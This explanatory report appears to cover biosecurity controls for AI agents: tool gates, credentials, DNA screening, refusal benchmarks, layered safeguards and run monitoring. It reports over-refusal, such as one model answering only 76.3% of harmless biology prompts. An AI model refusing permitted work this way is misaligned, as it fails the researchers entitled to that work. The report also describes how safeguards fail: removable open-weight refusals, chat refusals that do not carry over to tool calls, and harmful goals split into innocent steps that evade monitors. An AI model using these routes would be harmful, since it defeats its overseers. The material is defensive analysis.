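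An operator can keep the code runner off the internet, as the hospital does. Beyond that, the operator depends on data owners, because a substitute for a design tool is likely to be poor without the data behind the original. Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that much of the data held by drug and biotechnology companies is proprietary, so outsiders cannot get it. She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes, and suggests tiered access to the datasets most vulnerable to misuse.

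Guerra cites managed access to human genome data as a precedent, since it protects privacy without shutting out legitimate research. This is encouraging for unreleased datasets but less helpful for those already released, because people all over the world have copies.

### Tools that have to recognise their callers

*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards built into biological tools were ineffective against current AI agents.

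Scientists usually run these programs on their own computers. The program receives a file and some settings, but no login and no information about the user's employer or project. A rule about who may use it therefore has to rely on the request alone, and a scientist's request may be identical to an agent's.

This affects where an operator should put its checks. A hazardous tool is much safer if it admits only callers with a valid credential, because a tool that tries to pick out unwelcome callers lets in any it fails to recognise. Requiring a credential will sometimes stop a legitimate user who has lost her password, but that is the better mistake to make. The owner can enforce this requirement only if the tool runs on a server the owner controls.

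A single credential for the whole hospital is not enough either. If every call uses one shared password, the tool's owner can tell that the hospital is calling, but not which user the call is for or whether an agent is involved. The gate has the user's name, project and permission, but it may have only the supplier's description of what the tool can do, and no record of requests that don't go through it. Both the gate and the tool's owner need the caller's identity, because each has information the other lacks.

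The gate could attach a short statement to every call, signed so that the tool's owner can check that it really came from the hospital:

```
from         hospital gate (signature valid)
acting for   user 88, under permission 41
made by      AI agent
tool         protein_design
input        record 1042, lactase
```

The statement gives a user number instead of her name, so the supplier doesn't collect a list of the hospital's staff. The hospital can look up the number if the supplier raises a concern. The supplier still learns something about the hospital's research, which a commercial laboratory might mind much more than a hospital would.

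An operator can check for this gap by asking the supplier for a record of last week's calls and comparing it with the gate's log. If the supplier's record identifies callers only by the shared password, the supplier cannot apply rules to individual users. If the record includes calls missing from the gate's log, somebody is using the tool without going through the gate.

Identity also matters when someone orders DNA based on a design. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way of logging design work so that others can verify the record. It suggests that groups of DNA suppliers run a voluntary pilot in which customers submit these records. Suppliers would then have some evidence of where a sequence came from, as well as the sequence itself.

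Berke and colleagues want policymakers to commission a governance design process before anyone invests further in the technology. That order seems right, because somebody has to decide who may read the records, how long to keep them, and what happens to a customer who has none. At least at first, a missing record should lead to questions rather than automatic refusal, because many legitimate designs will come from tools that don't produce records.

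### Agents outside any operator's policy

If the hospital installed an open-weight model, its gate would still apply the same rules. The gap arises when someone downloads a model and connects it to free tools on a private computer with no policy.

Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found them comparable in capability to frontier models, the most advanced available. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", she said. She also called these models a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let organisations work without depending on another company. Those are good reasons for a hospital to want one, particularly if patient data must stay on its own computers.

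An operator cannot detect what outsiders do on their own computers, but it can detect its own staff bypassing the gate by comparing logs, as described above, or by checking research computers for unregistered language models. It can also make bypassing harder by storing the passwords for Locked tools in the gate, so that staff never have them.

Developers may one day build safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra said it was unclear whether they ever would, and that closed models can be tampered with too. Controls on things the agent cannot supply for itself are more dependable. A person with a modified model still has to ask someone else for a controlled dataset, time on a hosted design service or a physical sample, and the owner can refuse without knowing which model the person uses.

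### RAND's nine measures

For several of these gaps, someone other than the operator has to act. RAND's strategy of August 2026 sets out who could do what. It is based on defence in depth, which means using several different barriers because any one may fail. According to RAND's summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the researchers assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each stage before an attack, and then how each safeguard could make those stages harder.

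RAND (2026) groups the resulting nine measures by what they do. The table's last column matches each group to the attackers it is best suited to counter, following RAND's general argument.

| Purpose | Measures | What they cover | Who they are most likely to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 3 | Dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open-source models and managed access | Individuals with few resources |
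| Screen | 1 | Customers and products, for the biological materials an attacker would need | Individuals with few resources |
| Deter | 3 | Early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks | States and well-funded groups |
| Detect | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and sharing of warning signs | Determined attackers who get round the restrictions |

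A lone individual with little money or training may have no alternative if a supplier or service refuses them. A state can train its own scientists, run its own models and make its own materials, so restrictions mostly delay it. RAND thinks a state is more likely to hold back from an attack that would probably fail or be traced. Guerra similarly argues that safeguards in models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme.

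Tool blocks are a way of restricting access. They are most useful against people who rely on an agent to find and run the right program, when an organisation controls that agent. This fairly narrow group excludes states, many experts and anyone running their own model, so an operator shouldn't describe its policy as protection against biological weapons in general.

The gate's log could also help with detection. An attacker might try several AI models, ask more than one DNA supplier for a quote and buy materials from separate companies. Each company would have one ambiguous record, and only someone who could combine the records would have reason to worry. RAND argues that combining them requires a shared system that no single company, agency or country can build alone. Until that system exists, a hospital's log is useful mainly to the hospital. The hospital can at least decide in advance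 whom to contact at its model provider and its DNA supplier if something looks wrong.

RAND's strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the presenter of its podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). It may therefore give less weight to smaller attacks, and it does not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. RAND cautions that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

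### Why screening still works after a leak

Screening DNA orders offers some protection in all four of the gaps above. Nobody can withdraw information once it is public, but most people who have a DNA sequence and want the molecule must buy it from a company. The company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. This check works the same way whether the sequence came from a textbook, a closed model or a modified open-weight one. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that current AI tools do not let anyone manufacture a virus without vital parts of the biology supply chain.

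NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that tightens US rules on synthetic DNA and RNA and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software.

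The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must not run any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Otherwise, an agent connected to a synthesizer could turn a design into a physical molecule without contacting a supplier.

A hospital that receives this funding can build the requirement into its gate. Rule 4 in the earlier policy sends every order to a reviewer. A new version could accept DNA orders only from suppliers on the certified list, and the default would block all others before they reach a reviewer. The hospital has a strong reason to do this, because an institution can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for violations, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

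The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Some suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but the policy does not require it. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the rules don't cover the people whom screening could best stop. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier and would combine two bills. One of them, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

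Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. FAI, the think tank that published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), helped to organise the letter. The AI companies have an interest in screening because it puts part of the burden on another industry. The DNA makers' signatures are more persuasive because they would bear that burden, although firms that already screen would also gain if their cheaper competitors had to do the same.

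An attacker could also order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares US policy with efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, which could spread the practice faster than a treaty would. The effect depends on how many foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

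Screening can also miss new designs, because they may not be on a list of known dangerous sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists are insufficient if novel organisms become easy to design, though it considers that ability well beyond the AI systems available when it was written. Scientists have since used AI models to design complete viruses, as the RAND podcast notes, but these infect bacteria, not people. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has altered, and that developers will have to keep adapting it. Customer checks help because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

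In the other three fields, governments have relied on controlling materials for much longer. Someone with a leaked document still needs a licence for a strong radioactive source, and still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce. Controlling materials works less well for chemicals, because industry uses some of the relevant substances in large quantities and suppliers cannot treat every buyer as a suspect. Suppliers' checks therefore offer less protection when an agent orders chemicals than when it orders radioactive material, so the operator has more reason to review chemical orders itself.

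### The objection from public availability

Blocking an agent from reading a paper on the open web may seem pointless, since the user can open it in a browser. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this objection, because lack of access to public documents was not what held its beginners back. Restricting publicly accessible material could also slow science, as Axios notes, and every false block gives a researcher a reason to stop using the agent that her organisation supervises.

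The usual reply is RAND's argument that added effort may stop people who have few resources. The argument is plausible for a design program, which a beginner would struggle to install and run without the agent, but not for a published paper, which takes one click to open. No public study appears to have measured how many people give up in either case, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A blocked or reviewed call also leaves a record. Anthropic could investigate the five cases behind its account closures because the scientists were using its hosted service. Had they run a modified model on their own computers, no AI company would have had anything to examine. The cases are good evidence that this visibility is valuable, but weaker evidence about lone attackers, because the people involved were working scientists. Closing their accounts may also have only sent them elsewhere.

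That possibility counts against blocking too much. A user who meets a pointless block on a public paper may move to a tool that keeps no log, and the organisation then loses the record too. The reply is therefore convincing for design tools, restricted data and orders, where a block makes the user do substantial extra work or withholds something altogether. The objection mostly holds for published papers, so the hospital would do better to allow the call and keep the log entry.

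## Tool blocks and model refusals for the same hazard

Suppose somebody asks the hospital's agent for something hazardous that it can deliver only by calling a tool. The model may refuse, in which case the gate never receives a call. If the model makes the call, the gate may still block it. An operator with both safeguards needs to know how well each one works and whether they tend to fail on the same requests. The operator writes the gate's rules, but the developer largely determines how the model behaves.

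### What developers build into a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards against biological misuse by their function. Some limit what a model can do, mainly by removing hazardous material from its training data. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves its abilities in place. Classifiers and monitoring systems detect hazardous use and intervene, while access controls determine who can use the model. A final group supports defences outside AI companies, such as screening DNA orders.

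The taxonomy also marks how established each technique is. The published safety frameworks of all the Frontier Model Forum's member companies mention refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some mention data filtering. The taxonomy lists controlling how a language model works with biological tools, which is close to what a tool-call policy does, as an experimental or proposed technique. The Forum says this is because the tools have so many possible uses that it is difficult to define the permissible ones. Operators who write such policies therefore have no established industry practice to copy.

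Refusal training usually has two stages. Developers first train the model on requests paired with good responses, including refusals, until it produces similar responses. They then have it respond to new requests, score the responses, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for the conflict between these stages. The company trained one version of Beam, an open-weight model, for safety and another for capability, then merged them. In the scoring stage, the safety version's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Merging the two versions restored nearly all the lost answers but erased about half of the gain in refusals. The final behaviour is a compromise between several training goals, and an operator can find out what compromise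 a developer chose only by testing the model or reading somebody else's tests.

### The nuclear classifier

A content classifier is separate from the model, so a provider can change it without retraining the model. One of the few public examples outside biology is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch on 21 August 2025.

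NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons work from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list for sharing with a private company. The NNSA could not reveal secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

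The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of benign conversations could still label all 80 correctly. Even a small error rate matters because real conversations about nuclear topics are overwhelmingly harmless. If one in 1,000 were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

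The classifier raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic was then using it as an experimental addition on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

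Anthropic later listed the classifier among its past projects with the Department of Energy, in an announcement about the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in research. No later performance figures appear to be public, nor does any statement on whether the classifier now covers all traffic.

For agents, it matters whether a classifier reads what tools return. The Forum's taxonomy describes classifiers as scanning a model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic describes the nuclear classifier as labelling conversations. Neither description specifies whether this includes a document that a database returns partway through a task, or the arguments of a tool call. An operator should ask its provider about both and, until it has an answer, assume that only its own gate checks them.

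### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the training data is probably the developer's most thorough option, since a model cannot recall what it never learned. Whether filtering helps with an agent depends on what happens when a search tool supplies the missing material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch to study this kind of filtering. Their filter first checked documents against a list of keywords, and more than 90% passed without further review. In one version, they removed the rest. In another, used for the last phase of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

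The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, and no better than chance in one format. The questions covered knowledge that is not dangerous in itself but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, which is the usual way to run such tests safely.

O'Brien and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested their own models on the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model can therefore use hazardous material it never learned if something, such as an agent's search tool, adds that material to the conversation.

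This result has a narrow scope. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The researchers inserted each abstract, so no model had to find it, and they told Claude to make the questions trivial for a non-expert who had read it. The test shows that a filtered model can pick out a fact from a text, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could plan a project with that fact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the search tool could find the material without the model. That is a fair point about reading an abstract, but an agent may be able to do more with a paper than its user can.

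They also tried circuit breaking, a further round of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Models with this training were worse at answering the questions even when given the abstract. Developers can therefore partly restrict a model's use of supplied material, but a model trained this way would presumably also be less useful to a vaccine researcher who has permission to read the same text.

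*Deep Ignorance* suggests in a footnote that a provider could leave dual-use knowledge out of a closed model, keep it in a separate database, and open the database only to trusted users. The model could no longer answer from memory, so each use of the material would need a tool call, which a gate could check. This would address much of the problem that a gate can't stop a model from giving an answer it already knows. However, it would work only as well as the filtering of the training data, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that models may piece together worrying capabilities from data that looks harmless.

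### How often models refuse dangerous questions

Biology has the most detailed public evidence on refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio test of whether models refuse and answer the prompts they should. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, each of which went through three rounds of expert review.

| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
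|---|---|---|
| Topics with the highest risk | 249 | Refuse |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the general public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Answer everyone |

The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers and gave each model every prompt ten times. Three other language models then judged whether each response substantially provided the requested information. A response that did so counted as an answer even if it included a long warning.

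Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% on the 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and seven other Claude models also refused more than 90%. GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1%, the highest rate among open-weight models. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, so it would also interfere most often with ordinary work on pathogens. Most of its unnecessary refusals were on prompts close to the boundary between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse.

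The test counts a refusal of the 149 dual-use prompts as correct because the model has no evidence about who is asking. But a verified researcher on a vaccine team might ask the same questions, and for her those refusals would be false blocks. A gate that has her login and permissions can treat her differently, but it cannot make the model answer.

The scores also changed quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, within about three months of the first tests, using the same prompts and scoring.

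| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first test | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's improvement came with a new layer of blocking in Google's service, outside the model. The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by only about two percentage points, so Google made Gemini considerably more cautious without making it noticeably less helpful. The two declines matter more to an operator, because an organisation that chose one of those models in May for its refusals had a weaker safeguard by July, even if it had changed nothing.

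The models also shared a weakness on one topic, which the researchers did not name for safety reasons. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. An operator who used a second language model to check the first would probably have gained little on that topic.

BioTIER measures willingness to answer and does not check whether the answers are correct, so a high refusal score doesn't necessarily mean less danger. Each prompt was a single question in English, and the models had no tools. The test covers only biology, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemical, radiological and nuclear versions as future work. Operators therefore have no comparable figures for those three fields. A model's biology score is a poor substitute because developers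 may have put much more effort into one field than another.

Newer figures show higher refusal rates for some open-weight models. Reflection AI ran the same prompts on 13 open models, including its own. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%, while none of the others exceeded 35.9%. These scores are not directly comparable with SecureBio's. GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% in the earlier test, so the different set-up apparently raised its score by 14 percentage points. Reflection AI used different judge models, including GPT-OSS-120B itself, and ran each prompt three times instead of ten. Still, it is no longer safe to say that every open-weight model answers more than half of such questions. These refusals protect a hospital that runs the model as supplied, but they do little against someone who removes them.

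Reflection AI also gave Beam multi-step biology tasks with access to tools. All of the tasks were relevant to misuse, though some also had legitimate uses. Beam refused almost none of them. The tasks differed from the BioTIER prompts, so the contrast does not prove that having tools made Beam less cautious, but it raises the question of whether a model that refuses in conversation will also refuse to act.

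### Whether a refusal carries over to a tool call

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this directly with 2,304 prompts, about half of them harmful, in groups of three that shared the same underlying request. The first version was an ordinary chat message. In the second, the model had tools available and the prompt named the ones to use. The third added pressure to comply. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required approval or asked for protected personal data.

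The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and none concerned CBRN hazards. All five models were open-weight. For each model, the table shows the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools, without added pressure. The last column covers only the cases where the model's instructions included explicit safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call despite refusing in chat | Same, with safety reminders |
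|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given the same requests with tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289. Llama refused at almost the same rate in chat but made unsafe calls less than half as often, so the chat refusal rate did not reliably predict how either model would act with tools. Added pressure made Qwen and Mistral less safe and had little effect on the other models.

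Command R's low score is less reassuring than it looks because it partly reflects how much less the model used tools in general. It made tool calls for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It made them for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

Safety reminders helped every model, in some cases a great deal, but every model still made some unsafe calls. In Uppala's experiment with business software, a written instruction also worked much better for some models than for others.

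Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the wording changed along with the tools, since only the tool versions named a tool. Part of the difference may therefore come from the phrasing. They recorded each call without running it and studied single calls rather than long tasks. They did not test any of the large closed models, which refused biology questions fairly often in Lee and colleagues' study of tool choice. Developers put particular effort into training models to refuse requests about weapons, so the gap could be smaller for CBRN hazards. It could also be larger, because a scientific tool call often contains only a record number and a few settings, with nothing that resembles a dangerous question.

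Marshall and colleagues describe a test closer to the hospital's situation, BioSecBench-Refusal. It tests 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. An operator choosing a model for an agent should look for results of this kind first and treat chat scores as secondary evidence.

### How the safeguards differ

Refusals, classifiers and data filtering all come from the developer or provider, but they behave differently enough to compare each with the gate separately.

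| Safeguard | What it can use | Whom it covers | How it tends to err | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The whole conversation | Everyone who uses the model as supplied | Depends on the wording, and may not carry over to tool calls | The developer, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model |
| Content classifier | Whatever text the provider sends to it | Everyone who uses that provider's service | Flags harmless talk about a sensitive subject | The provider, at any time |
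| Filtered training data | Nothing at the time of the request | Everyone who uses the model as supplied | Has little effect on material that a tool supplies | The developer, when it trains a new model |
| Gate | Tool, arguments, results, login and permissions | Everyone who uses the organisation's agents | Misses anything that involves no call or that its rules don't mention | The organisation |

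The gate's main advantage is that it can look up a user's role and permissions, which the model cannot verify. The model can interpret the meaning of the conversation, which is its main advantage, so it may detect a worrying purpose in a long exchange that produces only ordinary-looking calls.

A provider can change its classifier overnight, whereas the gate's fixed rules change only when the hospital edits them. The hospital should therefore record the model's version with each log entry and repeat a small set of harmless test requests every month to find new false blocks. To learn whether the model's refusals of dangerous requests have weakened, it has to rely on trackers such as SecureBio's, because its own staff should not write dangerous prompts.

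BioTIER's July results are a good argument against loosening the gate when the hospital moves to a more cautious model, since the extra caution may disappear before anyone at the hospital notices. The rules on search and restricted files also have to be just as strict for a model with filtered training data. Such a model may appear to lack dangerous knowledge in a chat window, but the tools can supply it.

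### When the model and the gate disagree

The model either cooperates with a request or refuses it, and the gate would either allow the resulting call or block it. The operator should handle each of these four combinations differently.

When the model cooperates and the gate allows the call, the work goes ahead, as it does for almost everything the lactase team asks. The operator only needs to keep the log entry. A call that passes both safeguards may still be harmful, because both may miss the same hazard, so any sample of calls that a person reads should include some that neither safeguard flagged.

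The model may also refuse something that the gate would allow. For example, it might decline when a virologist with valid permission for the controlled virus dataset asks the agent to summarise last month's measurements. The gate logs nothing because no call reached it. The harness should therefore record refusals so that the hospital can find out how often this happens. It should not automatically pass refused requests to another model, since the least cautious model would then determine whether a request is refused.

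A human reviewer should instead compare the request with the permission. If the permission covers the request, the virologist can open the dataset without the agent, and the hospital can apply to the provider's trusted-access programme if the problem keeps happening. If the reviewer thinks the model was right to refuse, the permission is probably too broad, and whoever granted it should narrow it.

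In the opposite case, the model makes a call and the gate blocks it. The block should stand, whatever reasons the model gives, until someone with the authority to lift it has reviewed the call. Most such blocks will be false positives, like the block on the old lactase notes, and the remedy is to fix the rule or sort the folder. If the call was hazardous, the reviewer should also read the rest of the task, because a model that attempted the call may already have written out hazardous information from its training. The hospital should also report the case to the model's provider, which can correct the problem for all its customers.

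The last possibility is that the model refuses and the gate would have blocked the call anyway. The operator normally has evidence only of the refusal. To find out what the gate would have done, an engineer can submit a similar call, with a harmless record in place of the sensitive one, to a test copy of the gate that is not connected to any tools. This is worth doing because if the gate would have let the call through, the hospital was relying on the model alone.

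When the model and the gate both stop a request, how much the hospital learns depends on their reasons. If the model refused because of the content and the gate found no permission, the hospital has two separate pieces of information, though the missing permission may only mean that someone forgot to file a form. If the gate blocked the call because a language model inside it flagged the content, the two blocks provide largely the same information. In either case the request stays blocked, and the user gets the name of a person to contact. This could easily happen to a vaccine researcher in her first week who has no permissions yet.

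The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring a suspicious request can sometimes replace refusing it, because an outright refusal may lead a malicious user to try other routes, making the misuse harder to detect. A provider with an investigations team may be able to do this, but a hospital should not let a hazardous design or order go ahead to monitor the user.

### The arithmetic of two layers

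Developers often say that several imperfect safeguards combine into a strong defence. The Frontier Model Forum adds the condition that the safeguards should fail independently. A small calculation shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose a model stops 95% of hazardous requests and a gate, tested separately on the same requests, stops 80% of them. Out of 1,000 hazardous requests, the model lets 50 through. The number that also get past the gate depends on the gate's block rate for those 50, which may not be 80%.

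| How the failures are related | Model lets through | Gate then stops | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, so the gate stops 80% as usual | 50 | 40 | 10 (1%) |
| Partly shared, so the gate stops only half | 50 | 25 | 25 (2.5%) |
| Fully shared, so the gate stops none | 50 | 0 | 50 (5%) |

The share of hazardous requests that gets through is the share the model misses multiplied by the share of those that the gate also misses. If the failures are independent, this is 5% × 20%, or 1%. If the gate misses everything the model misses, it is 5% × 100%, or 5%, and the gate adds nothing for these requests, although it would still block 80% of hazardous requests when tested alone. The share could also be below 1% if the gate is strongest where the model is weakest.

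An operator therefore learns little from the gate's overall score. It needs to know how the gate performs on the requests that the model doesn't refuse, which are likely to be the difficult ones. A request may get past a trained refusal, a classifier and a keyword rule because it looks like routine research. In BioTIER, most of the 52 models failed to refuse the same topic, which is an example of shared failure, at least among language models.

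The best way to make the two safeguards fail more independently is to base them on different information. If the gate uses another language model to judge whether a request seems dangerous, its mistakes will probably overlap with those of the agent's model. A check on whether this user has a current permission for this dataset is unaffected by wording that misleads the agent's model. The check can still fail, for example if somebody granted the permission carelessly, but there is little reason for its failures to coincide with the model's.

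The 95% refusal rate may also be lower for tool calls if it comes from a chat test. Gupta and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of Llama's refusals in other domains did not carry over once the model had tools. At that rate, the model would stop about 71% of the requests instead of 95%. With the same gate, about 6% would get past both the model and the gate if their failures are independent, and as many as 20% if they overlap completely. The gate would then provide most of the protection, which an operator who had read only the chat results would not expect.

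Independent mistakes also block more legitimate requests than overlapping ones. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests and the gate wrongly blocks 5%. If the gate also blocks every request the model wrongly refuses, researchers lose 50 requests in every 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, they lose 69. The hospital can reduce the gate's false blocks by fixing its rules, since it controls them and has a log of every block. The model's 2% is harder to reduce, and hospitals usually have to apply for trusted access or choose a different model.

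## Monitoring the agent and testing the policy

Most of the gate's rules apply to one call at a time, but a hazardous project may consist entirely of calls that break no rule. Suppose the hospital's agent finds a published paper describing a design method, opens a dataset on a virus, and writes a script that applies the method to the data. The literature search is Open, the user has permission for the dataset, and the code runner accepts any script that stays offline. Together, the three calls may give the user much of the capability of a design tool that the user has no permission to run.

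Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* argues that organisations should oversee an agent's evolving plan rather than each response separately. The Frontier Model Forum advises monitoring tool calls and agent activity differently from chatbots, because the relevant signals may be spread over tool calls, code, data access and many steps of work. Much of a scientific agent's activity consists of record numbers, file paths and program settings rather than the sentences a chat monitor processes. A monitor can interpret these only if it has information about what they refer to and the order in which the agent used them. The Forum also notes that data for building classifiers of tool calls may be hard to find, so a hospital is unlikely to be able to buy a well-tested one.

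### How well monitors follow a sequence

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 records of agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In one part, a user splits a harmful goal into three to 13 requests that look innocent on their own. This part contains 582 harmful runs and 583 comparable harmless ones. Language models monitored each run as it unfolded and scored it for suspicion from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the monitors at settings that wrongly flagged at most 10% of the harmless runs.

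The open-weight model Gemma 4, used as the monitor, flagged 78% of the harmful runs when it read only the agent's current message and 94% when it could also read everything that came before. The single-message result is better than one might expect, but in many of these runs the agent did something plainly harmful well before the final step. That made them easier to flag than the hospital's paper, dataset and script would be.

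A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it is instructed to judge. A version that judged the intent of the whole conversation flagged 96% of the divided requests, but it was no better than chance on runs in which hidden instructions in a tool's result had hijacked the agent. A version that read the same history but judged the agent's current action did well on both. An operator should therefore instruct its monitor to judge the agent's current action in light of everything before it.

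The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as timely if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the call that achieved the goal. On the divided requests, the best monitor's first flag was timely in only 50% of harmful runs, and for some monitors the figure was about 14%. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag gives a reviewer very little to judge, so she may clear a run that later becomes hazardous.

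The benchmark does not focus on CBRN hazards, and one language model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated the tools' results. Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't measure how well a monitor would work against someone deliberately trying to avoid it. Still, the timing results are a good reason to fix some pauses in advance, such as before an order, instead of relying on the monitor to time them all.

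### What to log

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring and logging, because the agent's actions pass through it. The hospital's gate already records the user, tool, arguments, decision and rule for each call. To follow a sequence of calls, the log also needs the assigned task, the agent's plan and any changes to it, and its requests for more access. Homeland Security Newswire's list adds attempts to contact outside services or people, human approvals and overrides, and the reasons the agent gives at important points. The log should also include the versions of the model, tools and policy, so that reviewers can work out why the same request had two different outcomes.

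Every entry should have a task number that sub-agents inherit. Without one, a job that the main agent divides among three sub-agents looks like three unrelated jobs. Here is a shortened record for the lactase project:

```
task        2207, user B. Osei, permission 41
assigned    find papers, design variants of record 1042, draft an order
versions    model A, policy 2

step 1      literature_search       ALLOW    12 papers
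step 2      protein_design 1042     ALLOW    file 7731
step 3      read_file, old notes    BLOCK    folder not checked
step 4      request for access      SENT     to head of group
step 5      place_order             REVIEW   senior biologist
```

A reader can follow the whole job in a few seconds without seeing any of the documents. But the entry "code runner, ALLOW" doesn't show what a script did, so the hospital has to keep the script itself. It should store scripts separately, under rules as strict as those for the most sensitive data they use.

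The log should label the agent's stated reasons as such, as the gate does for reviewers. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log, so the harness should write it to storage the agent has no password for.

### Comparing the sequence with the task

The monitor needs a description of the task to compare the run with. For task 2207, the permission already lists the user, the project, the design tool and the permitted inputs. Osei can add a line describing the expected work, such as a few dozen papers, one enzyme and one order. This takes her a minute and makes later disagreements easier to settle.

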